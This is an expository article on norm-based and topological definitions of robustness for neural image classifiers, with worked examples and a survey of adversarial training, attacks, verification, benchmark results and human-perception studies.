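# Topological and norm-based definitions of robustness for neural classifiers

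## Decision regions, distances and open sets

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, and a neural classifier computes that label with a neural network. A classifier is robust when small changes to its input leave the label unchanged. Definitions of robustness differ in how they make "small" precise. Norm-based definitions fix a distance in advance and require the label to stay the same for every input within that distance. Topological definitions require only that the label stay the same on some open set around the input, which may be arbitrarily small. Some definitions count a classifier as robust only if it gives every input the same label, while others count every network whose output varies continuously, even if it is badly trained.

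### Scores, labels and regions

A network that classifies images receives each image as a list of n pixel values, so every image is a point in the n-dimensional space Rⁿ. When there are several classes, the network computes a score for each one, and the label is the class with the largest score. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write this rule as k̂(x) = argmax f_k(x), where f_k(x) is the score of class k on input x. When there are only two possible answers, a single score and a threshold are enough. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, discusses a network that outputs the probability that an image shows a stop sign; the answer is "yes" if the probability exceeds 0.9.

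The scores of a typical network vary continuously with the pixels, but its label is discrete and can change only by jumping. A decision region is the set of inputs to which the classifier gives a particular label. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) describes these regions as dividing up the whole input space, so every input lies in exactly one of them (given some rule for ties). The decision boundary consists of the inputs that have inputs with a different label arbitrarily close to them. If each score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, every region is a convex polyhedron. The regions of a deep network are not this simple, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate them by polyhedra at each step of their search for the nearest boundary point.

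Adversarial examples led people to study this geometry closely. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the term for inputs made by applying "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" to ordinary examples, so that the model outputs a wrong answer with high confidence. In one case from *DeepFool*, a network labels an image "whale", and adding a faint pattern to the pixels changes the label to "turtle". An earlier method produces the same label change on that image but needs a larger perturbation. The size of an adversarial perturbation is therefore an upper bound on the distance from the original image to the decision boundary, and a better search may lower that bound.

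### Three norms

Any talk of distance needs a way to measure the change r that turns one image into another. A norm gives every vector a length. Only the zero vector has length zero, multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its length by the size of that number, and the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. Many functions satisfy these conditions. Three of them recur in work on robustness:

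| Norm | Length of a change r | Length of (3, −4) | Shape of a ball in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | sum of the absolute entries | 7 | diamond |
| l2 | square root of the sum of the squared entries | 5 | disc |
| l-infinity | largest absolute entry | 4 | square |

In symbols these are ‖r‖₁, ‖r‖₂ and ‖r‖∞. A norm ball contains all inputs within a stated distance of a given input.

Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One change brightens a single pixel by 0.05, and another brightens every pixel by 0.001. The single-pixel change is smaller in l2, where the lengths are 0.05 and 0.1, but fifty times larger in l-infinity, where the lengths are 0.05 and 0.001.

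### A classifier with 10,000 pixels

These distances can be calculated by hand for a simple classifier whose inputs are greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, so n = 10,000. Half of the pixels have weight +1 and the other half −1, so the weighted sum w·x is the total brightness of the first half minus that of the second. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts this sum into a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier outputs "yes" when the score is above 0.9. This is a one-layer neural network, which statisticians call logistic regression.

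A threshold on the score is equivalent to a threshold on the sum. σ(z) exceeds 0.9 exactly when its denominator, 1 + e^(−z), is less than 10/9, which means that e^(−z) is less than 1/9 and z is greater than ln 9, about 2.197. The "yes" region is therefore everything on one side of the flat surface w·x = ln 9.

An input with w·x = 12.197 has a score of about 0.999995 and a margin of 10 in units of the weighted sum. An image has this sum if its +1 pixels are on average only 0.0024 brighter than its −1 pixels.

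To reach the boundary, a change r has to lower the sum by 10, and r alters the sum by w·r. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the effect of r in terms of its l2 length:

|w·r| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖r‖₂.

Here ‖w‖₂ is the square root of 10,000, that is 100, so r must have an l2 length of at least 10/100 = 0.1. For l-infinity the corresponding limit is

|w·r| ≤ ‖w‖₁ ‖r‖∞,

because if no pixel moves by more than t, the sum moves by at most t times the total of the absolute weights. That total is 10,000, so the largest pixel change must be at least 10/10,000 = 0.001. (Both limits are cases of Hölder's inequality, which *Dot Product and Vector Norms* states for general pairs of norms.)

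Darkening every +1 pixel by 0.001 and brightening every −1 pixel by 0.001 attains the minimum distance in both l2 and l-infinity. The sum falls by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, which puts the image exactly on the boundary. The change has an l2 length of √(10,000 × 0.001²) = 0.1 and an l-infinity length of 0.001. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier in general, the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by ‖w‖₂ in l2 and by ‖w‖₁ in l-infinity.

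A change of 0.001 per pixel is less than an ordinary image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so lose everything below 1/255 of the range, about 0.004. They argue that a classifier should not rationally respond differently to two inputs when every pixel differs by less than the precision of the data. They explain why classifiers do so anyway with the same arithmetic as in the example. If the weights on n pixels have average size m and every pixel moves by ε in the worst direction, the weighted sum moves by εmn. This change grows with the number of pixels, while the l-infinity length stays at ε. With 100 pixels in place of 10,000 and the same margin of 10, the boundary would be at an l-infinity distance of 0.1, a visible change. With a million pixels it would be at 0.00001. This comparison holds the margin fixed, but a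 classifier for larger images may well have larger margins, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how any particular network behaves.

### Open sets and boundaries

Topological concepts do not depend on a particular distance, but they are easiest to define using one. The open ball of radius r around a point is the set of all points less than r away from it.

A point is an interior point of a set if some open ball around it lies inside the set. On the number line, 0.99 is an interior point of [0, 1] because the open ball of radius 0.005 around it lies inside the interval. The interior of a set is the collection of its interior points, so the interior of [0, 1] is (0, 1), the same interval without its endpoints. A set is open if all of its points are interior points. The interval (0, 1) is open, but [0, 1] is not, because every open ball around 1 contains numbers greater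 than 1.

The boundary of a set consists of the points around which every ball contains both members and non-members of the set. The intervals (0, 1) and [0, 1] have the same boundary, the points 0 and 1. Adding the boundary to a set produces its closure, so the closure of (0, 1) is [0, 1]. A set that contains its boundary is closed.

The balls in the definition of an open set have no minimum size. Close to the boundary, the ball around an interior point may have to be very small, as a drawing in *Open and Closed Sets* illustrates. Whether a set is open also depends on the surrounding space. In an example from the same text, the interval from 0 to 5 without its endpoints is open on the number line, but as a segment in the plane it has no interior points, because every disc around one of its points contains points off the line. For classifiers, openness therefore depends on which inputs count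 as possible. Hornischer admits only realistic images, not every combination of pixel values, and considers open sets within that smaller space.

In the 10,000-pixel example, the "yes" region is open because any input with margin m above the threshold has an open l2 ball of radius m/100 around it in which every answer is "yes". An input with w·x = ln 9 scores exactly 0.9, and its answer is "no" because a "yes" requires a score above 0.9. The "no" region therefore contains the whole decision boundary and is closed.

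A topology on a set of inputs is a choice of which subsets count as open. The whole set and the empty set must be open, and so must any union of open sets and any intersection of finitely many open sets. The open sets defined by distances in Rⁿ satisfy these rules, but so do many other choices, some of which do not come from any norm.

A set is path-connected if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous path that stays inside the set. A disc is path-connected, but the union of two separate discs is not. If the set of possible inputs is path-connected and a classifier's score is continuous, then any two inputs that receive different answers are joined by a path, and the score equals the threshold somewhere along it. For example, along a path from an image with score 0.99 to an image with score 0.1, the score takes every value in between, including a threshold of 0.9.

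### Continuity and two stronger properties

A function f is continuous at a point a if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that f(x) is within ε of f(a) whenever x is within δ of a. The function x² is continuous at every point. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some point is not continuous there, since no δ works for a tolerance of 0.5.

Wagner's *Advanced Calculus* defines uniform continuity as requiring, for each tolerance, one δ that works at every point of the set. The function x² is not uniformly continuous on the real line. With a tolerance of 1, a δ of 1 works at a = 0, but at a = 1,000 δ must be below 0.0005, and it keeps shrinking as a grows.

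A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant. For example, the function 3x has Lipschitz constant 3. Every Lipschitz function is uniformly continuous, because δ = ε/L works everywhere, but not every uniformly continuous function is Lipschitz. The square root is uniformly continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, but no L is large enough because its slope grows without limit near 0.

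Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that almost all neural networks on Rⁿ are continuous unless they include a discontinuous component such as a step function. Many standard building blocks, including convolution, max pooling and softmax, are also provably Lipschitz, with a constant that depends on the norm. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the score in the 10,000-pixel example has Lipschitz constant 100/4 = 25 for the l2 norm on inputs and 10,000/4 = 2,500 for the l-infinity norm.

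### One radius for all inputs, or some radius for each

Continuity and uniform continuity differ in the order of two phrases, "for every point" and "there is a δ". Two requirements on a classifier differ in the same way:

- There is a radius ε > 0 such that, for every input x, the label does not change within ε of x.
- For every input x there is a radius ε > 0 such that the label does not change within ε of x.

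The first requirement calls for a single radius that works for every input, while the second allows the radius to depend on the input. Hornischer calls the first kind of robustness uniform and the second non-uniform, and abbreviates them as ∃∀ ("there is … for all") and ∀∃ ("for all … there is"). In practice, a norm-based definition is usually stricter than the first requirement because the value of ε is chosen in advance.

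In the 10,000-pixel classifier, the l2 radius of a "yes" input is its margin divided by 100, so the input with margin 10 has radius 0.1 and an input with margin 0.01 has radius 0.0001. Every "yes" input has a positive radius, but no positive number is smaller than all of these radii, because the margins can be arbitrarily close to zero. The "yes" inputs therefore meet the second requirement but not the first. The "no" inputs fail even the second, but only because of inputs on the boundary, which are classified "no" and have "yes" inputs arbitrarily close to them.

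The two requirements coincide on any finite set of inputs, because the smallest of finitely many positive radii is still positive. Test sets are finite, so measuring the radius at each test image cannot distinguish between them. The requirements can differ only on an infinite set of inputs, such as a continuous range of images that extends up to the boundary.

### The same open sets, but different constants

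The second requirement does not depend on which norm measures the radius. All norms on Rⁿ produce the same open sets, and the reason is that any two of them differ by at most constant factors. For the norms above, every vector r with n entries satisfies

‖r‖∞ ≤ ‖r‖₂ ≤ √n ‖r‖∞,

‖r‖₂ ≤ ‖r‖₁ ≤ √n ‖r‖₂,

‖r‖∞ ≤ ‖r‖₁ ≤ n ‖r‖∞.

If a set is open under l2 distance, each of its points has an l2 ball of some radius s inside the set. In n dimensions, l2 distance is at most √n times l-infinity distance, so the l-infinity ball of radius s/√n around the same point fits inside that l2 ball, and the set is also open under l-infinity distance. Conversely, if a set is open under l-infinity distance, each of its points has an l-infinity ball of some radius s inside the set. That ball contains the l2 ball of radius s with the same centre, so the set is also open under l2 distance.

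Johnson (2012), in *Notes on the equivalence of norms*, proves the general case by comparing an arbitrary norm with l1. Because norms scale, it is enough to consider vectors whose l1 norm is 1. These vectors form a closed and bounded set, and the other norm is continuous on it, so it attains a smallest value C₁ and a largest value C₂. None of the vectors is zero, so C₁ is positive. The other norm of any vector therefore lies between C₁ and C₂ times its l1 norm. Any two norms are then within constant factors of each other, because both are within constant factors of l1.

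The theorem holds for every n, but its constants grow with n, and *Equivalence of vector norms* shows that they cannot be made smaller. The vector whose entries are all 1 has l-infinity length 1, l2 length √n and l1 length n, so it attains the upper limit in each of the three lines. For two pixels, the l2 length is at most 1.41 times the l-infinity length. For 10,000 pixels, it can be 100 times as large. The two radii in the worked example, 0.1 and 0.001, differ by this factor of 100 because the worst change there moves every pixel by the same amount.

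These factors matter when converting a guarantee from one norm to another. Suppose an engineer has proved that the label of the example input stays the same when every pixel changes by less than 0.001. The inequalities then guarantee the same label for any change with an l2 length below 0.001, although the true l2 radius is a hundred times larger.

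## Robustness within a fixed norm radius of one input

The standard definition of robustness concerns one input at a time. A classifier F is robust at an input x, for a chosen norm and a chosen radius ε, if every input x′ in the norm ball of that radius has the same label as x:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x).

An input in the ball that the classifier labels differently from x is an adversarial example for that norm and radius. Izza and Marques-Silva (2025), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, give the definition in this form for every lp norm, including l1, l2 and l-infinity. Huang and colleagues define the robustness radius of x as the largest radius for which the ball contains no adversarial example.

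A small example from Izza and Marques-Silva has inputs with a single feature. The training points 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 have label 0, and the points 0.7 and 1.0 have label 1. The linear classifier that standard software fits to these points switches from 0 to 1 at about 0.695, so it labels all five correctly. The robustness radius of each point is its distance from this threshold, which is about 0.295 for the point 0.4 and about 0.005 for the point 0.7. With ε = 0.1, the classifier is robust at every training point except 0.7. With ε = 0.3, it is robust at every training point except 0.4 and 0.7.

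The definition requires the classifier to give x and nearby inputs the same label, but that label need not be correct. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is robust at every input, in every norm and at every radius. Benchmarks therefore usually measure robust accuracy, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines as the fraction of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the "cat" classifier has a robust accuracy of 10%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, the fraction of unmodified test inputs labeled correctly, because leaving the input as it is counts as an allowed change.

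### From smallest perturbations to adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest l2 change that would make a network output a chosen wrong label, and found changes too small for people to notice. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) instead fixed the size of the change and searched for its most harmful direction. Their fast gradient sign method uses the network's loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The method calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction. The altered image is a corner of the l-infinity ball of radius ε around the original. They also trained networks on images altered this way, which was the first form of adversarial training.

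Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal of this training as a min-max problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write it as

min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ).

Here θ stands for the weights of the network f, xᵢ is a training image with correct label yᵢ, δ is a change to the image, and L is the loss. The inner maximum is the highest loss anywhere in the ball around one image. The outer minimum is over the weights, so training adjusts them to keep these worst-case losses low.

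A low enough worst-case loss implies robustness. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which equals −ln p when the network assigns probability p to the correct label. If the loss is below ln 2 (about 0.693), then p is above 1/2 and the network predicts the correct label. So if the maximum loss over the ball around an image is below ln 2, the network classifies every point in that ball correctly.

Madry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), because it cannot be calculated exactly for a large network. PGD usually starts at a random point in the ball and moves each pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss. If a step leaves the ball, PGD returns to the nearest point inside it before the next step. Each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that adversarial training takes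 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

A poor approximation can produce a network with no robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares methods that take only one gradient step per image. A network trained with the fast gradient sign method at a radius of 4/255 had a robust accuracy of 61.58% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a radius of 8/255, robust accuracy was 0%, although clean accuracy was still 84.89%. A variant that adds random noise to the image before the step reached a robust accuracy of 41.65% at the larger radius.

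### Attacks and proofs

Robust accuracy is hard to compute because a ball contains too many images to check one by one. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard for lp balls even for very small networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Researchers instead bound the value from above with attacks and from below with verification.

An attack searches the ball for an adversarial example. Finding one proves that the classifier is not robust at that image. If the attack fails, the score counts the image as robust, even though a better search might have succeeded. The score is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

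AutoAttack, the usual standard, runs four attacks in sequence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically and maximise different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label, and the fourth makes random changes to square patches of the image without using gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, one training method scored 51.31% against PGD with 50 steps and 42.43% against AutoAttack, both at a radius of 8/255.

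AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. MeanSparse adds a component to a trained network to suppress small variations in the network's internal values. One MeanSparse network on RobustBench's public leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, but 73.10% under an attack that approximates the added component when calculating gradients. Another network's robust accuracy on the leaderboard fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when researchers restarted the random search 30 times. Croce and colleagues exclude some kinds of classifier, including those with random outputs or zero gradients, because they defeat standard attacks without necessarily being more robust.

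Verification means proving that the ball contains no adversarial example. For the 10,000-pixel classifier, the limit on how far the weighted sum can move already proves this for every image in the ball, without checking each one. For a deep network, a verifier can calculate similar limits layer by layer, but they tend to become too loose because they combine worst cases that cannot occur together. The proof may then fail even though the network is robust at the input. The fraction of images that are classified correctly and verified is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

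The two bounds nearly meet for one small network on the RobustBench leaderboard that was trained to be easy to verify. At a radius of 8/255, verification proves the network robust on 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and 32.64% are still classified correctly under attack, so only 40 of the 10,000 images remain undecided. However, the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds on their leaderboard because the lower bounds are often far too low for networks trained without verification.

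### Benchmark settings and results

The most common test on CIFAR-10 uses the l-infinity norm with ε = 8/255. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, and an attack may change each value by at most 8. The usual l2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. For ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual l-infinity radius is 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studies ImageNet networks trained and tested at this radius.

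Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report the highest CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 among the works discussed here, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on a mixture of real photographs and images from a generative model. Wang and colleagues (2024) report the highest ImageNet result among these works. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, lists a lower ImageNet figure for a MeanSparse network. The table compares these results with others.

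| Test | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | Vision transformer ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 73.10% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | Network of Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
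| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | Vision transformer ViT-L/2 | 97.00% | 86.06% | Wu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | Vision transformer ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

All the robust accuracies are upper bounds. Wu and colleagues tested their own network with AutoAttack, and it leads the first entry on RobustBench by 1.26 points. The stronger attack lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy by 2.18 points, so a lead of this size could disappear under further testing. However, the vision transformer has a standard design, without an added component that interferes with gradients. Bunzel still names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 network, with the earlier figure of 75.28%. *Sensitivity as a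 Double-Edged Sword* (2026) places WideResNet-94-16 first, as does the corrected leaderboard.

Robustness has improved greatly since the work of Madry and colleagues, but even WideResNet-94-16 still often fails within the ball. It labels 93.68% of the test images correctly, and 73.71% keep their correct label under AutoAttack, which can change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. The attack therefore turns a correct label into a wrong one for about one test image in five.

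Robustness also tends to reduce clean accuracy. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found a mean loss of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.52 points on ImageNet. Many of the CIFAR-10 comparisons use a similar architecture because no figure exists for the exact one, but the exact matches alone give a similar loss of 7.92 points.

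Small changes to an image can also mislead vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. One such model, CLIP, converts images and text into vectors and can classify an image by finding the label whose text vector is closest to the image's. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained image encoders to match the output of a CLIP text encoder, using more than a billion captioned images. Their best network, the ViT-g/14 in the table, mislabels about 16% of unaltered ImageNet test images, and attacks within 4/255 cause errors on about another 13%. Networks without adversarial training do much worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all such networks to below 10%. These tests cover only classification, so they do not measure how often small changes mislead a chat model that answers open questions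 about an image.

### Why the choice of norm matters

All norms on Rⁿ have the same open sets, so the choice of norm does not affect whether some ball around an input has a constant label, but it can affect whether a ball of a given radius does. It can also reverse which of two classifiers is more robust at an input. Suppose linear classifier A gives each of 10,000 pixels a weight of 1 or −1 and has margin 10 at the input. Its distance to the boundary is then 0.1 in l2 and 0.001 in l-infinity. Linear classifier B uses only one pixel, with weight 1, and has margin 0.05 at the same input, so its distance is 0.05 in both norms. Classifier A is therefore more robust than B in l2 but less robust in l-infinity.

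| Classifier | l2 distance to boundary | l-infinity distance to boundary | Robust for l2, ε = 0.07? | Robust for l-infinity, ε = 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.001 | yes | no |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | no | yes |

A is vulnerable to tiny changes spread over the whole image, and B to a larger change in one place.

The balls used in benchmarks differ in the same way. Wang and colleagues test ImageNet networks with radii of 4/255 in l-infinity, 2 in l2 and 75 in l1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing all of them by 4/255 stays within the l-infinity ball, but gives an l2 length of about 6.1 and an l1 length of about 2,360, far outside the other two balls. Changing one value from 0 to 1 stays within the l2 and l1 balls but is about 64 times the l-infinity radius. Neither the l2 ball nor the l1 ball contains the other. A network can therefore be robust on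 one of these balls and fail on another.

The results Wang and colleagues collected include a reversal like that of A and B. All the networks below were adversarially trained for l-infinity only.

| Network | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, 2 | l1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| ViT-g/14 | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

ConvNeXt-L is more robust than Swin-B in l-infinity but less robust in l2 and l1. The differences are small, between 0.9 and 1.7 points. In every row, l1 accuracy is below l-infinity accuracy by a much larger margin. Part of this gap may come from the radii, since a radius of 75 in l1 is not necessarily equivalent to one of 4/255 in l-infinity.

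### Training for several norms

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh asked whether one network could be robust in several norms at once. They proved that, in a simple statistical model of the data, a classifier must give up some robustness to one type of change to gain robustness to another. They also trained networks on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, using either the most harmful of several types of change for each image or all of them together. None of these networks was as robust to each type as a network trained for that type alone.

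Later methods have reduced this trade-off without eliminating it. *Generalist++* (2025) reports ImageNet networks trained for l-infinity changes up to 4/255 and l2 changes up to 64/255. For one architecture, its method raised clean accuracy from 68.46% to 68.70% and union robustness by 0.95 points. Union robustness counts an image only if the network resists the attacks in every norm tested. The l2 radius of 64/255 is about 0.25, an eighth of the radius Wang and colleagues use, so an ImageNet network described as "l2-robust" in one work may not count as robust in the other.

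*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) includes two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. The network trained for l1 robustness alone correctly labels 8,706 of the 10,000 unmodified test images, compared with 8,174 for the network trained for l1, l2 and l-infinity robustness together. The 5.3-point gap is consistent with training for more norms reducing accuracy on unmodified images, but the networks come from different research groups, and other differences in training may explain part of it.

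Increasing scale can also improve robustness in several norms. ViT-g/14 was not trained for l2 or l1 robustness, yet it exceeds the previous best results of l-infinity-trained networks by about 14 points in l2 and 13 points in l1. This does not refute Tramèr and Boneh, who compared against networks trained for each norm separately. Testing their claim at this scale would require equally large networks trained for l2 alone and for l1 alone.

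Tests in several norms are useful even for networks trained in one. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten networks from the l-infinity leaderboard at five radii in l-infinity, five in l2 and four in l1, and argues that this uncovers failures that a test in one norm would miss. The l1 results of Wang and colleagues support this. ConvNeXt-L labels 77.0% of unmodified images correctly and 57.7% under l-infinity attack, but only 22.2% under l1 attack.

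### What the definition settles and what it leaves open

For a given norm, radius ε and input, a classifier is either robust or not. A single adversarial example within that radius shows that it is not, and anyone with access to the network can check the example by measuring its distance from the input and running the classifier on it. A proof of robustness guarantees that no change of size up to ε will alter the label. Because the criterion is definite and checkable, different groups can compare networks on a common leaderboard.

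The definition does not set the radius. Croce and colleagues use values from earlier work, which researchers chose so that the correct label should stay the same throughout the ball, but people might not give every image in the ball the same label. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small lp changes as necessary but not sufficient. The choice of radius has a large effect on scores. The best method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* has a robust accuracy of 76.14% when trained and tested at a radius of 2/255, 62.12% at 4/255 and 42.43% at 8/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests each network at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 to show how its accuracy declines as the radius grows.

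The definition also leaves open which inputs to consider. Izza and Marques-Silva distinguish between allowing every point in the input space, only points that satisfy stated constraints, and only points that follow the distribution of the data. They observe that most work on adversarial robustness implicitly restricts inputs to the data distribution, while the most rigorous verification methods allow every point. An adversarial example with pixel values that no camera would produce counts against a classifier if every point is allowed, but may not count if inputs must follow the distribution.

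In practice, robust accuracy is measured on a finite sample of images. Wang and colleagues run AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet images, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports accuracies on a random sample of 1,000. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 60%, the sampling standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, more than the gap between the first two CIFAR-10 networks in the benchmark table. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images to save computing time, and its scores are about half a point higher than those on the leaderboard. Even the full test set provides only one point per region from which to measure robustness. Huang and colleagues point out that an input near the edge of a large region with a constant label has a small robustness radius, while an input deeper in the same region would have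 a larger one.

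## Where norm balls and human judgement disagree

Researchers use a norm ball to represent the changes to an input that should not affect its label. The oracle, the source of correct labels for the task, determines which changes these are. For photographs and handwritten digits the oracle is usually human judgement, so researchers can test a norm ball by showing people images from it.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ask whether nearness in the usual norms is necessary or sufficient for an image to look like the original. Nearness is necessary if every image that looks like the original lies in the ball, and sufficient if every image in the ball looks like the original. They conclude that it is neither, because the ball leaves out harmless changes and can include changes that make people see a different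 object.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

Moving a photograph one pixel to the side hardly affects what a person sees, but it can change almost every pixel value. In the extreme case of a 100 by 100 image of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, the shift swaps black and white at every pixel. The change has an l-infinity length of 1 and an l2 length of 100, the largest possible values for an image of this size. Brightening a whole photograph by a tenth of the pixel range changes the pixels less, but it still gives an l-infinity length of 0.1, more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255.

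Sharif and colleagues use two small colour photographs that Engstrom and colleagues had earlier shifted and rotated slightly. A network labelled the altered dog "cat" and the altered horse "truck". Each altered image is at least 0.87 from its original in l-infinity and at least 15.83 in l2, about 30 times the usual CIFAR-10 radius in either norm. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks trained to resist l-infinity changes remain vulnerable to small rotations and translations.

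Enlarging the ball to include these changes does not work. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image with every pixel at 0.5 is within l-infinity distance 0.5 of every other image. The balls of radius 0.5 around an image of a dog and an image of a truck therefore both contain this grey image, so a classifier that labels the dog and the truck correctly cannot be robust at both.

Edits to colour and texture can also fool networks without looking wrong to people. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), online workers saw an original image and an edited one for three seconds and chose the more realistic. They chose the edited image 47.6% of the time for colour edits and 43.3% for texture edits, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. The workers were not asked what the images showed. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*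 (2025) tested labels directly by covering photographs from ten ImageNet classes with geometric patterns. Six participants had a mean accuracy above 93% at every difficulty level, while the accuracy of several networks fell sharply even at the easy level. An adversarially fine-tuned network did much better than those networks.

### Harmful changes inside the ball

Images of different things can also be close together under pixel norms. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared handwritten digits from MNIST, including a 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart in l2. In his example, digits of other classes are closer to an image than noisy copies of it are, whether distance is measured by l1, l2 or l0 (the number of pixels that differ).

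Sharif and colleagues tested the effect on 399 online participants, who each chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. One group saw original images, another saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered to fool both the network and people. The alterations were similar in size for the last two groups. For the digits, a team member made the third group's images by hand in a photo editor. For CIFAR-10, an algorithm lowered SSIM, a standard measure of how similar two images look, while keeping the images within the chosen distance of the originals.

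| Distance from original | Images | Accuracy on originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0, under 5% of pixels on average | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2, 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The CIFAR-10 distances are large by current standards. An l2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual radius of 0.5, and an l-infinity distance of 0.1 is about 25/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. Their results show that balls of these sizes contain images that people label differently, but do not show this for the smaller balls used in current benchmarks.

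### Digits that people relabel and robust networks do not

If the correct label changes inside the ball, a classifier that meets the definition of robustness there must mislabel some of the images in it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call an altered image an invariance-based adversarial example if the alteration changes the oracle's label but not the classifier's. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is the extreme case of this invariance. A less extreme one first turns every pixel darker than 0.5 black and every other pixel white. Most small changes then have no effect, but a faint stroke that turns a 1 into a 4 can also disappear.

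To find out whether real networks make such errors, Jacobsen and colleagues used a program to alter MNIST test digits. For each one, it searched the training digits of other classes for a close match. It could rotate a candidate by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 of the 28 pixels in each direction, shear it by up to 20% and resize it by up to 50%. For l-infinity, the program changed each pixel's value in the test digit by at most 0.3 towards its value in the match. For l0, it grouped the differing pixels into clusters and tried to keep only those that turned one digit into the other. The successful l0 alterations changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels.

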